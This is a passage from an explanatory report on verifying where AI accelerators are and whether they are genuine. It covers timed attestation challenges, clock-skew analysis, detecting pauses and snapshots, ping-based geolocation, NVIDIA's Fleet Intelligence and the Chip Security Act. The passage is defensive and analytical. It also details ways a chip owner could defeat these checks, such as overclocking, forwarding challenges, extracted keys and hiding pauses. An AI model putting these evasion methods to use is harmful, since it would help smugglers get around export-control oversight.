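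The signature is a much bigger obstacle. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing system, explains that the GPU derives its signing key from a secret in its fuses and from measurements of its firmware. A program without that secret cannot sign a valid report. The owner would have to extract a key from a genuine chip or get the chip to sign false readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that have already broken NVIDIA's system at low cost, and notes that NVIDIA does not claim to protect against advanced physical attacks. A verifier might therefore want a test that still works after a key has leaked.

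### Timing a task

In one such test, the verifier gives the device a task and times the answer with its own clock, so a false timestamp doesn't help the owner. The task depends on a fresh nonce, so the device cannot prepare the answer in advance. An emulator usually needs many instructions to imitate one instruction of the real chip, so it should answer late.

Seshadri, Luk and colleagues (2005), in *Pioneer*, applied this idea to a slightly different problem, detecting altered software on an ordinary PC. Their test has four steps:

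1. The verifier sends a nonce.
2. The PC runs a short program that calculates a checksum over its own instructions, reading them in an order that depends on the nonce.
3. The PC returns the checksum.
4. The verifier checks that the value is right and that it arrived in time.

An attacker who has altered the program can still get the right checksum by reading from a clean copy kept elsewhere in memory. The cheapest way that Seshadri and colleagues found to do this adds two instructions to each pass through the program's main loop, which costs 0.6 processor cycles. The loop therefore has to run enough times for that cost to exceed anything the attacker could save elsewhere:

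number of passes > c × a ÷ o

where c is the processor's speed, a the most time the attacker could save and o the added cycles per pass. The processor ran at 2.8 GHz. An attacker with an instant network connection and a well-prepared memory cache could save 0.2516 milliseconds, so the minimum was about 1.2 million passes. The researchers used 2.5 million, to allow for variation in the network. The whole test took about 49 milliseconds, and cheating added 0.54 milliseconds, or 1.1%.

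They ran it for two hours at each of two places on a local network, and it detected the altered program every time. At one place, it also raised false alarms in 5 of 60 runs of the unaltered program because the network was slower than they had allowed for. Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues later built a similar system for a company network, described in *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*. It detected attacks across ten network links, even though cheating took the attacker only 1.7% more time on average.

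Virtual machines are harder to detect than emulators because most of their instructions run directly on the processor at full speed. Seshadri and colleagues had considered and dismissed a hypervisor attack on Pioneer. *Pioneer and Virtualization* (2005), a blog post published the month their paper was presented, argued that they had made unfounded assumptions about how hypervisors work, and that VMware's existing product already proved Pioneer vulnerable.

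### Measured margins on GPUs

A program that imitates a GPU on ordinary processors should be much easier to catch, because GPUs do so much work in parallel. In *Rendering on Real Silicon*, Noever and McKee (2026) compared web browsers on 13 different GPUs with automated browsers, some of which drew their graphics in software. Software drawing took about five times as long. This was a small pilot with a light task, and a task that uses the whole GPU produces a wider gap.

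In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) designed a task of that kind for NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU. As in Pioneer, a program calculates a checksum over itself, but it runs on all 108 of the GPU's processing units and uses all their registers, so an attacker has no spare capacity. An SGX enclave on the same machine sends the challenges and times the answers.

| Run | Time |
|---|---|
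| Unaltered program on the A100, average | 0.4941 s |
| Alarm threshold | 0.4964 s |
| One added instruction per loop, shortest run | 0.4966 s |
| One added instruction per loop, average | 0.4977 s |
| Same checksum on a server with two AMD processors | 21.6 s |
| Same checksum on an Intel server | 102 s |

The AMD server took about 44 times as long as the GPU, even though it only had to calculate the answer. Emulating the GPU instruction by instruction would take even longer. A verifier on the other side of the world could easily detect a delay of 21 seconds.

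The margin for detecting altered software on a genuine A100 is only 0.2 milliseconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which gives a false alarm in about 0.5% of honest runs, and the verifier then repeats the test. These figures are for a version without the self-modifying instructions that were meant to stop an attacker from reading a clean copy. With those instructions, the GPU reached only 75% of its top performance because it spent so long waiting for new instructions, and an attacker might be able to use the remainder. The researchers think GPU makers could fix this.

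Monfared and colleagues designed timed challenges specifically for AI governance. Their most practical one tests memory. The verifier first stores a large block of random data on the GPU, then sends nonces at unpredictable times and asks for a hash that requires data from all over the block. With a 60 GB block on an H100, answers came more than 350 milliseconds faster when the data was in the GPU's own memory than when it was in the host computer's, a difference large enough that it would be detectable over the internet. A device without enough fast memory should therefore fail, whatever time its clock shows. However, the block takes up most of the GPU's memory for as long as testing continues.

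Monfared and colleagues also tried puzzles that a GPU solves by trial and error. The solution times are random, with a standard deviation as large as their mean, so one answer gives little information. Detecting a 10% slowdown reliably would take several hundred answers. Running a large language model on the same GPU also slowed the answers, so a late answer can come from a genuine chip that is busy. They did not calculate error rates for any of their tests.

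### Overclocking, faster hardware and forwarding

All these tests rely on the verifier knowing how fast the genuine hardware is. Seshadri and colleagues assumed that nobody had overclocked the processor or replaced it with a faster one, but the owner of a licensed chip could do either. Running Pioneer's processor 1.1% faster, at 2.83 GHz, would offset all the time that cheating adds, and on the A100 a 0.7% increase would be enough.

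A signed counter reading helps here if the owner sped up the chip by fitting a faster crystal, since a 0.7% change would appear as an extra skew of about 7,000 ppm. It doesn't help if the counter runs from a separate signal and the owner raised the multiplier that sets the processor's speed. In that case, the manufacturer would have to lock the multiplier or report it in the signed message.

An owner could also pass a challenge to a faster machine elsewhere. Seshadri and colleagues rule this out by connecting the verifier directly to the PC by cable, or by having the network's administrator block other connections during the test, but in a licensing scheme the administrator works for the owner. Ivanov and colleagues rely on network delay instead. Their threshold is 2.3 milliseconds above the average time, so an identical GPU in a neighbouring building could probably answer in time. They suggest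 shortening the task until the margin is smaller than any network delay.

For a remote verifier, a longer task makes altered software easier to detect but makes it harder to detect that the challenge was forwarded to a faster GPU. If the connection's delay varies by 10 milliseconds, the task has to last about 1.4 seconds before a 0.7% slowdown stands out. In that time, a GPU that is 5% faster saves almost 70 milliseconds, which is enough to send the challenge to another country and back.

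Putting the verifier's timer in an enclave on the owner's machine avoids the network, but the verifier again needs a clock it can trust. If a hypervisor slowed the enclave's counter by 1%, the altered A100 program would appear to take 0.4927 seconds and pass. Ivanov and colleagues treat attacks on SGX's own defences as outside their scope.

*Catching the Cuckoo* studies an attack in which an impostor computer forwards each challenge over a fast link to a captive genuine machine, whose TPM signs the answer. The paper's protocol uses a smart card to request the answers and measures how long they take in the TPM's own ticks. Its experiments showed that the extra link could be detectable at realistic speeds.

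If each chip must sign its answer with its own key, forwarding a test to another genuine chip works only if the owner has extracted that key. Even then, the owner needs a real GPU of similar speed for each test. The verifier should challenge all the GPUs at once, because one GPU could answer for many missing ones if they were tested in turn. Two SAGE tests on the same A100 would take about twice as long as one.

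*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes identifying the GPU that did the work by its pattern of memory access times, as with the two L40s. Over six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, a typical processing unit's time varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. The times also depend on the GPU model's layout. NVIDIA's B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, and reaching memory on the other piece takes about 30 cycles longer, a delay that a forger would also have to reproduce.

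Alpay and Alpay argue that a challenge forwarded to another GPU would fail because it would return that GPU's pattern. Their argument holds only if the owner cannot replay a recorded pattern. A test like SAGE could first establish that the measuring program is unaltered, but the measurement would then also depend on SAGE's narrow margins. Their main comparison was between two different GPU models, so the evidence that the pattern distinguishes chips of the same model comes from other studies.

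### What an interruption does to the clock

Passing a timed challenge shows only that suitable hardware was working when the challenge arrived. To learn what the hardware was doing an hour earlier, the verifier has to look for interruptions in the series of clock readings.

When a chip loses power, its counter and uptime normally return to zero, so the uptime in its next report shows when it restarted. If a report at noon gives an uptime of 7,200 seconds, the chip started at 10:00. If the previous report came at 03:00, the chip was off for at most seven hours. It could have been off for much less, because it may have kept working until 09:55 without sending reports.

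If somebody stops the clock signal to the counter for an hour but keeps the power on, the counter then continues from its old value. The offset drops by 3,600 seconds and the uptime is an hour too short, with no restart to explain it. The rest of the chip also stops if it runs from the same signal, but it may keep working for the whole hour if it runs from a different one, and the readings are the same in both cases.

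If the hypervisor keeps the counter running while a virtual machine is paused, the virtual machine resumes with the right time and its offset shows no trace of the pause. If the hypervisor freezes the counter, the offset drops by the length of the pause, as if the clock had stopped.

A snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual machine's entire state. Suppose the owner takes one at 10:00, when the uptime is 100,000 seconds, and restores it at 15:00 together with its counter. The uptime is 100,000 seconds again, so the offset has dropped by five hours. If the machine reported an uptime of 114,400 seconds at 14:00 and 100,060 seconds at 15:01, the two reports would show that the counter had gone backwards. Without any report between 10:00 and 15:00, the restored snapshot would look like a five-hour pause.

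| Event | Counter's offset | Skew afterwards | Uptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-off | A new series begins | Nearly the same | Restarts from zero |
| Stopped clock | Drops by the length of the stop | Same | Too short by the length of the stop |
| Pause, counter running | No change | Same | Correct |
| Pause, counter frozen | Drops by the length of the pause | Same | Too short by the length of the pause |
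| Restored snapshot | Drops by the time since the snapshot | Same, unless the machine is now on another server | Returns to an earlier value |

An accelerator's own hardware counter is a physical register that keeps counting while software on the host computer is frozen, so pausing or restoring a virtual machine on the host should not affect it. If a supposedly physical chip reports a value it has already passed, with no restart in between, software may be supplying the readings. This would be better evidence of emulation than an unusual skew, though a well-designed emulator would never produce such a reading.

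### A one-minute pause in a month

Whether a pause is visible depends on how well the verifier knows the chip's skew. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so a 60-second pause lowers the average skew over that time by

60 ÷ 2,592,000 = 0.000023, or 23 ppm

The counter on a chip with a true skew of +20 ppm would gain 51.8 seconds over 30 days of continuous operation. With a 60-second pause, it ends up 8.2 seconds behind instead, which looks like a skew of about −3 ppm. A verifier that has only the readings from the start and end of the period, and knows only that the crystal was cut to within ±50 ppm, would see nothing unusual.

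If the manufacturer had measured the skew as +20 ppm to within 1 ppm, the verifier would expect a gain of between 49.2 and 54.4 seconds. A loss of 8.2 seconds would then be obvious. In general, the shortest pause that stands out is roughly

uncertainty in the skew × time between reports

plus the round-trip time of the messages.

| Time between reports | Skew known to within 50 ppm | Skew known to within 1 ppm |
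|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.18 s | 0.004 s |
| 1 day | 4.3 s | 0.09 s |
| 30 days | 130 s | 2.6 s |
| 1 year | 26 min | 32 s |

With a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the hourly limit in the last column would be about 0.014 seconds.

Knowing the skew to 1 ppm over a month requires a correction for temperature. The 20 ppm change expected in an overheated server adds up to 52 seconds over 30 days, almost as long as the pause.

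Frequent reports help to distinguish a pause from an overheated crystal, even without a factory measurement. In 30 days of daily reports, a single 60-second pause would change the measured skew by about 694 ppm on one day and leave the other 29 unchanged. An overheated crystal would change the skew a little every day. But an owner could instead pause the chip for two seconds every day, which adds up to the same 60 seconds and lowers every daily estimate by 23 ppm. To notice this, the verifier would again need an earlier measurement of the skew.

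### Hiding a pause

Software that controls the counter can hide a pause from the suspended program or from an outside verifier, but hiding it from both is difficult. If a hypervisor suspends an enclave for a minute and then restores the old counter reading, the enclave cannot measure the gap. But its clock is then a minute behind, and any comparison with a correct outside clock will reveal the difference.

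Alternatively, the hypervisor can keep the counter running while the enclave is suspended, so that its reading is correct when the enclave resumes. Comparing the counter with an outside clock then shows no error, but the counter jumps by a minute between the enclave's readings. TriHaRd's limit on counter jumps is meant to catch this.

The owner could also resume with the old reading and then run the counter slightly fast until it catches up. At 8% above its normal rate, the counter would make up a minute in 12.5 minutes. If the verifier asks for a report only once a day, at a predictable time, it will not detect the pause. A check during the catch-up would show that the clock is behind or running fast.

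The check should use the verifier's own clock, or an authenticated time server that answers promptly, because the owner could pause a whole group of machines together. The verifier should also choose when to run the check.

A suspended device cannot answer challenges until it resumes, so a missing or late reply can expose a pause even if the counter is always right. Monfared and colleagues send challenges at random intervals of up to two minutes. A one-minute pause would coincide with at least one challenge about 75% of the time, and a two-minute pause always would. The verifier would catch somewhat fewer pauses than these figures suggest, because the reply to a challenge that arrives near the end of a pause may be only slightly late.

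A late reply can have other causes, such as a network fault. If other machines on the same connection replied on time, a general network fault is unlikely, but a loose cable or a busy processor on the late machine could still explain the delay.

### Innocent interruptions

Machines that have not been tampered with also restart, pause and change their clocks quite often. In Kohno and colleagues' computer room, administrators tended to reboot the PCs at around eight in the morning, which reset the timestamp counters to zero. On one of those mornings, some kind of maintenance also seemed to change the skews of several machines slightly. When the researchers excluded the days before that maintenance, the largest difference between one PC's daily skew estimates fell from 5.32 to 4.05 ppm.

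Power management can look like a brief pause. Unplugging one laptop running Linux made its clock offset jump, after which the offset continued at the same skew. Under Windows, the same laptop had a large skew just after starting on mains power, possibly because it was charging its battery, and the skew settled later. Data-centre chips don't have this problem, but firmware that puts an idle chip to sleep could have a similar effect if the chip's counter also stopped.

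Cloud companies move virtual machines between servers to balance load or repair hardware. A move briefly pauses the machine and puts it on a different crystal, so the offset may drop and the skew may change at the same time. Restoring a virtual machine from a backup after a disk failure gives the same readings as restoring a snapshot to gain time. A working counter can also appear to go backwards, because a 32-bit counter that advances a thousand times a second returns to zero after 49.7 days.

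Some of these explanations are easy to rule out. A wider counter does not run out, and signed reset and restart counts show whether a chip went through a normal restart. For other interruptions, the verifier can compare machines. A power cut or planned update usually affects a whole rack at about the same time, so a single chip that goes silent for six hours while its neighbours keep reporting deserves a closer look. The chip may still have been out for repair, and the owner's maintenance records could support that explanation, but they are not independent evidence because the owner writes them.

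## What reported time shows about relocation

A chip that goes silent for six hours may have been under repair or in transit, and its reset counts don't show where it is now. A verifier can try to infer the chip's location from its clock rate, which changes slightly with the surrounding temperature, or from the time a signal takes to reach the chip and come back. Clock rate is a poor guide to location, while round-trip time is much better and can be measured without the chip's clock.

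### Reading temperature from a clock

The Tor network conceals who is communicating with whom by passing traffic through several relays. A website can use it to hide its server's address. *Hot or Not* (Murdoch, 2006) showed how somebody might find the server anyway. Visits to the site make the server work harder, which heats it and changes the frequency of its clock crystal. That change appears in the timestamps the server sends to anyone who contacts its ordinary internet address.

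Murdoch tested this on a private copy of the Tor network. One computer repeatedly downloaded a 10 MB file through Tor for two hours, with up to ten requests at a time, then stopped for two hours before starting the cycle again. A second computer requested a timestamp directly from the server every one to two seconds. Murdoch removed the constant part of the skew by fitting a line above the points, as Kohno and colleagues had done, then fitted shorter lines to see how the rest changed.

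The extra work warmed the server by only 1 to 1.5 °C, but the change in skew was clearly visible. The skew of each of two PCs varied over a range of about 0.3 ppm. To check that heat caused the change, not the busy software, Murdoch also warmed a PC from outside for two hours at a time and saw the same pattern.

One PC's clock sped up as it warmed, the opposite of what Murdoch expected. He suggests that the PC had either a temperature-compensated oscillator that overcorrected or a crystal with a different temperature curve. Either way, a verifier who doesn't know a board's curve cannot tell warming from cooling. In a message to a Tor mailing list, *Revealing tor hidden services by their clock skew* (2006), he also warned that his results came mainly from a private network and that a real attack would be messier.

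### From daily temperature to a place

Murdoch suggested that an observer could also leave the server alone and let its surroundings change its temperature. The hottest time of day would give the local time, and so the longitude. Over several months, the changing length of the day would give the latitude. He didn't test either idea.

The Earth turns 15° an hour, so a one-hour error in the daily peak means an error of 15° of longitude, or about 1,670 km at the equator. That is too coarse for some cases that matter to export control. Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen, for example, are about 12° apart, so their daily peaks should differ by only about 50 minutes. Office hours wouldn't distinguish them either, because Malaysia and China share a time zone. Latitude would be more informative, since the length of the day hardly changes over the year in Malaysia but varies by more than five hours in Beijing.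 However, a smuggled chip could run for months before the difference showed.

Measuring the cycle through Tor is also difficult because a web server reports its time in whole seconds. Zander and Murdoch, in *An Improved Clock-skew Measurement Technique for Revealing Hidden Services* (2008), reduced the rounding error by timing each request to arrive close to when the server's clock ticks. Their program aims to have one request arrive slightly before the tick and the next slightly after it. It halves its next timing adjustment if two successive answers fall on opposite sides of the tick, and increases it by half if they fall on the same side.

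| Route to the web server | Median error, random timing | Median error, synchronised timing |
|---|---|---|
| Local network | 501 ms | 0.06 ms |
| Private Tor network with relays around the world | 517 ms | 10 ms |

With this accuracy, the idle server's clock showed a daily pattern even when measured through Tor. The skew fell during the night and rose suddenly in the morning. With random timing, noise hid the pattern.

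Zander and Murdoch recognised the server from such patterns by comparing the changes in skew they saw through Tor with direct measurements of 19 candidate machines. They picked out the right one after 139 minutes, compared with 287 minutes for random timing. They didn't work out where the server was. A sudden rise in the morning may well have come from the building's heating or from people arriving at work, in which case it would be a poor guide to the position of the sun.

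### Cooling, workloads and a moved laptop

In one of Murdoch's measurements, the room's temperature changed by about half a degree over a day or so, and the skew changed by 0.15 ppm. A data centre's cooling is meant to keep the air steadier than that, although the temperature may vary more in a centre that cools with outside air. Such a small change in skew also takes time to detect. By Polčák and Franková's formula, it takes 11 minutes if the delays of the fastest packets differ by 0.1 milliseconds, and more than 18 hours, most of the daily cycle, if they differ by 10 milliseconds.

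Murdoch proposed estimating the outdoor temperature from the proportion of time that a thermostat keeps the air conditioning running. This could work in an office where the cooling switches on and off and the clock shows each switch, but it wouldn't work in a data centre that adjusts its fans and chilled water continuously.

Changes in workload are a bigger problem. When Murdoch ran a program designed to heat a PC's processor, the temperature varied by about 5 °C and the skew by about 3 ppm, about twenty times the change in skew he saw from the room alone. He also mentions a rack-mounted PC that warmed by 3 °C because its neighbour was busy. If an AI chip's workload has a daily rhythm, it may follow the customers' day instead of the local one. For example, a chip in Malaysia that serves users in California is busiest during the Malaysian night. The owner could also schedule work to make the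 chip appear to be somewhere else. Murdoch's method would work best on a chip that trains one model at a steady load for weeks.

The average skew is no more useful for finding a chip. The laptop that Kohno and colleagues moved from place to place kept almost the same skew. A move to a much cooler hall might change a chip's average skew by a few ppm, but so could a new fan. If the skew changed just after a power cut, the verifier would have reason to ask questions but no indication of where the chip had gone.

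A verifier that can request signed reports can more simply have the chip report its own temperature. The skew would then serve mainly as a check on that reading, because skew should change with temperature along the board's known curve.

### How far a signal can travel

A signal's travel time limits distance directly. Suppose a server at a known place, which engineers call a landmark, sends a challenge at t₁ and receives the answer at t₂. If the chip is at distance d, the signal travels at speed v and the chip takes time p to prepare its answer, then

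t₂ − t₁ ≥ 2d ÷ v + p

The cable may be longer than the straight line between them, which is why the two sides need not be equal. As p cannot be negative,

d ≤ v × (t₂ − t₁) ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most about 100 km between the two ends.

Glass slows light by about a third, and radio signals through the air are faster. Some financial traders already use microwave links between cities for this reason, and an owner with enough money could do the same. A cautious verifier would therefore use the speed of light in a vacuum, which allows 150 km per millisecond. For a landmark in Singapore, the shortest possible round trips are:

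| Location of the chip | Distance from Singapore | In fibre | At the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3.1 ms | 2.1 ms |
| Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan | 1,980 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Beijing | 4,480 km | 45 ms | 30 ms |

An answer that arrives within 13 milliseconds cannot have come from any of the three Chinese cities, however good the owner's connection is.

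Real networks are slower than these limits because cables take detours and routers add delay. A chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 8 milliseconds to answer, which would show only that it was within 800 km of the landmark by fibre, or 1,200 km by the cautious figure, but would still rule out China. The margin is much smaller near a border. Hanoi is about 130 km from China, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the answer arrived within 1.3 milliseconds, or 0.9 by the cautious figure. Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must be within the allowed distance of each one.

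### Which clock has to be right

The landmark subtracts one reading of its own clock from another, so the clock doesn't need to show the right date. Its skew hardly matters either, because an error of 50 ppm over 10 milliseconds is half a microsecond, or 50 metres. But the landmark does have to be trustworthy. If somebody made its clock run at half speed, an answer from Shenzhen that took 26 milliseconds would appear to take 13. A false position for the landmark would be just as damaging.

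The chip's clock doesn't appear in the formula, so the owner gains nothing by falsifying it. If the chip did the timing, the owner could slow its clock to a tenth of its proper speed, and a chip in Shenzhen would then report a round trip of 2.6 milliseconds and seem to be within 260 km.

The chip's speed also matters if the landmark allows for slow signing. If a chip takes 100 milliseconds to sign its answer, the formula gives a useless limit of more than 10,000 km. The landmark could subtract 100 milliseconds from every measurement, but an owner who ran the chip 8% fast would then save 7.4 milliseconds and make the chip seem 740 km nearer. It is better to do the slow work beforehand. The chip and the landmark first agree on a secret key, and the chip signs that exchange without any time limit. In the timed part, the chip only has to calculate a short code from the key and a fresh nonce,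 which can take microseconds.

A chip's owner can delay its answer, but cannot send it before the unpredictable nonce arrives or make the signal travel faster than light. The owner can therefore make the chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. A quick answer shows that the chip is near, but distance, a congested network or a busy processor could all explain a slow one.

This protection disappears if the software treats delay as an estimate of distance instead of an upper limit. Suppose a smuggled chip is in Shenzhen and the landmarks are in Taipei, Seoul and Tokyo. All three are closer to Shenzhen than to Singapore, so by adding the right delay to each answer, the owner could make the chip appear to be in Singapore. A landmark in Singapore would prevent this, because the chip could not answer it quickly enough.

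### Tying the answer to one chip

Any computer in Singapore can answer a nearby landmark quickly, so the answer must depend on a key that only the licensed chip holds. If a computer in Singapore passes the challenge on to the real chip in Shenzhen, the extra journey adds at least 17 milliseconds. But if the owner has extracted the key, a cheap computer in Singapore can answer for a chip located anywhere. The attacks on NVIDIA's attestation that Monfared and colleagues cite are therefore as serious for location checks as for signed clock readings.

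The key also has to be inside the accelerator. If a separate security chip or the host computer held it, the owner could leave that part in Singapore and ship the accelerators to China.

Murdoch's heating experiment suggests that a verifier might be able to check this by giving the accelerator a random pattern of busy and idle periods and seeing whether the skew of the security chip's clock follows it. Murdoch estimated that his method could carry 2 to 8 bits an hour, with a chance of 2⁻ⁿ that an unrelated machine would match n bits. Ten bits would therefore take between 75 minutes and five hours, and an unrelated machine would have about a one in a thousand chance of matching them. Nobody appears to have tried this on accelerators, and the owner might defeat it by heating the security chip whenever the accelerator is supposed to be busy.

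Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using the chip, because a customer in China could rent one in Malaysia over the internet. The US Commerce Department has separate rules on such remote access. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules concern countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

### NVIDIA's location software

In late 2025, The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters report that NVIDIA had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software would reportedly use the chips' security features and the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. Customers would choose whether to install it. An NVIDIA official said it would locate a chip about as well as other internet services can.

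The software is now part of a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. A program on the host computer collects data about the GPUs, and each GPU signs measurements of its configuration with a key that NVIDIA has certified. NVIDIA checks these measurements daily or on demand. The service supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but signed checks work only on the newer two generations. It therefore cannot tie the location of a Hopper chip, such as an H100 or H200, to a key in the GPU.

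On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. The service is meant to help these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA says the service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and that it will continue to check customers' sites after delivery. The company gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

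EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the service judges location from server data and communications delay. How well it works against a dishonest owner depends on whether the GPU itself signs the message that NVIDIA times, which NVIDIA's description of the service doesn't specify. If the program on the host answers the timed message and the GPU signs a separate report once a day, the owner could leave the host in Singapore and forward the daily check to a GPU in China. The check would still pass if it had no tight time limit.

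American calls for location checks also led China's cybersecurity regulator to question NVIDIA about possible backdoors. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* quotes NVIDIA's assurance that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". A location check doesn't need a way to disable the chip. NVIDIA also says that the program on the host cannot change the machine's configuration, and it has published the source code so that customers can inspect it.

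### CSET's assessment

The most detailed public assessment of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In it, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compare ways of locating chips by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They favour timed signals, which they call ping-based location verification, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. They consider pings more robust than other electronic location methods, inventory software, and inspections by post or video. Pings are also cheaper than physical inspections and easier to use on large numbers of chips.

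They support the system with reservations. They think it would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, at a price that is feasible but not trivial, but they say its shortcomings are significant, reduce its net value and have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal in fibre covers that distance and back in only 0.32 milliseconds, so this accuracy would require a landmark close to each data centre and an extremely quick reply. It is usually enough to identify the country, but it wouldn't show that a chip had moved to another building in the same city.

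CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. To avoid conflicts of interest, it recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results. An independent operator also makes sense technically, because the verifier has to trust each landmark's clock and position. CSET would also let companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to require a particular one.

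### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

NVIDIA's engineers may be less doubtful. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, gave to MIT Technology Review. Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could implement the measures, though they never put this in writing. NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence already offers a form of location check, which lends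 some support to Foster's account. But its ability to resist a determined owner still seems untested.

The Chip Security Act doesn't require pings. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and lets the department choose among several kinds, including software, firmware and on-site audits. Rehman objects that the audits would be "periodic" instead of random, which would give owners time to prepare. Pings have less of this problem, because an owner can't bring chips back from another country in the milliseconds before a reply is due.

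In early December 2026, the bill was about to become part of the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) had reported in November that three chip measures might be included, and Newsroom America names the Chip Security Act as one of the three. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites a Politico report of 3 December that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled his support for the chip bills. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) says that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. Congress had not yet passed the final bill. If that bill kept the March version's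 deadline and the president signed it in December, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

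## Setting an alarm on clock reports: false alarms and forged skew

Under any mechanism the Commerce Department required, somebody would have to decide which odd results to investigate. Clock readings never match a prediction exactly, so a verifier that investigated every deviation would investigate every chip every day. But if it waited for a large error, it would miss small changes that last for months, such as a replacement crystal that runs 1 ppm slower than the original. Quality engineers have the same problem with machines that slowly go out of adjustment, so they add up the small errors and investigate when the total is too large to be chance.

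### Adding up small errors

The verifier first records a baseline, which consists of the chip's normal skew s and the normal spread of its errors σ (the standard deviation). It then predicts the offset in each new report and calculates how far the reading is from the prediction:

predicted offset = last offset + s × time since last report

e = measured offset − predicted offset

z = e ÷ σ

If the clock hasn't changed, a running total of z should stay fairly close to zero. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, plots such a total for a process whose average rises partway through. The total stays near zero for the first seven samples and climbs from the eighth, but the plot has no formal limit at which to raise an alarm.

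The CUSUM method (short for "cumulative sum") adds a limit. It keeps two totals, one for a clock that runs faster than predicted and one for a clock that runs slower:

L⁺ = max(0, previous L⁺ + z − κ)

L⁻ = max(0, previous L⁻ − z − κ)

The verifier raises an alarm when either total exceeds a threshold. The allowance κ, measured in standard deviations, stops ordinary errors from building up. Neither total can go below zero, so a long normal period doesn't cancel out a later change.

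Suppose a chip has a skew of +20 ppm, so its clock gains 1,728 milliseconds a day. Its daily errors have a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds (about 0.5 ppm). The verifier sets κ to 0.5 and the threshold to 5. After the fourth report, the owner fits a crystal that runs 1 ppm slower, which lowers the expected daily gain to 1,642 milliseconds.

| Day | Gain since last report | Error e | z | L⁻ |
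|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,748 ms | +20 ms | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,688 ms | −40 ms | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1,736 ms | +8 ms | +0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,716 ms | −12 ms | −0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,652 ms | −76 ms | −1.9 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1,628 ms | −100 ms | −2.5 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 1,672 ms | −56 ms | −1.4 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 1,632 ms | −96 ms | −2.4 | 6.2 (alarm) |

L⁺ stays at zero throughout. No single error reaches three standard deviations, a common limit for individual readings, but the total passes 5 on the fourth day after the change.

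The statistics software company SAS describes choosing κ and the threshold by the average run length, which is the expected number of samples before an alarm. The run length should be long while nothing has changed and short after a change. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the settings in the example give a false alarm about once every 465 reports, which is one every 15 months for a single chip but about 215 a day for 100,000 chips. Raising the threshold to 8 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer, close to one in 10,000 reports. The verifier would then take between five and six days, on average, to detect the new crystal, instead of about four.

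Real errors are not independent, because a warm week pushes seven readings in the same direction. False alarms will therefore be more common than calculated here, so a verifier would have to measure the actual rate on chips that nobody has tampered with.

### A detector for cars

The closest test of this method on real hardware comes from cars. A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, that run the brakes, steering and engine. Most of them share a cable called the CAN (Controller Area Network) bus. Messages on the bus carry a code for their content but no timestamp and nothing to identify the sender, so a hacked unit can send messages that appear to come from another unit.

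*Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection* (Cho and Shin, 2016) describes a detector that recognises each control unit by its clock. It mainly addresses masquerade attacks, in which an attacker silences one unit and sends its messages from another at the same rate. The researchers who remotely stopped a Jeep Cherokee on a highway needed this method to control its brakes, because the collision-prevention system switched itself off when they added false messages to the genuine ones.

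Most CAN messages repeat at a fixed interval, which the sender times with its own crystal. A receiver can therefore estimate the sender's skew from the arrival times alone. The detector does this in batches of 20 messages:

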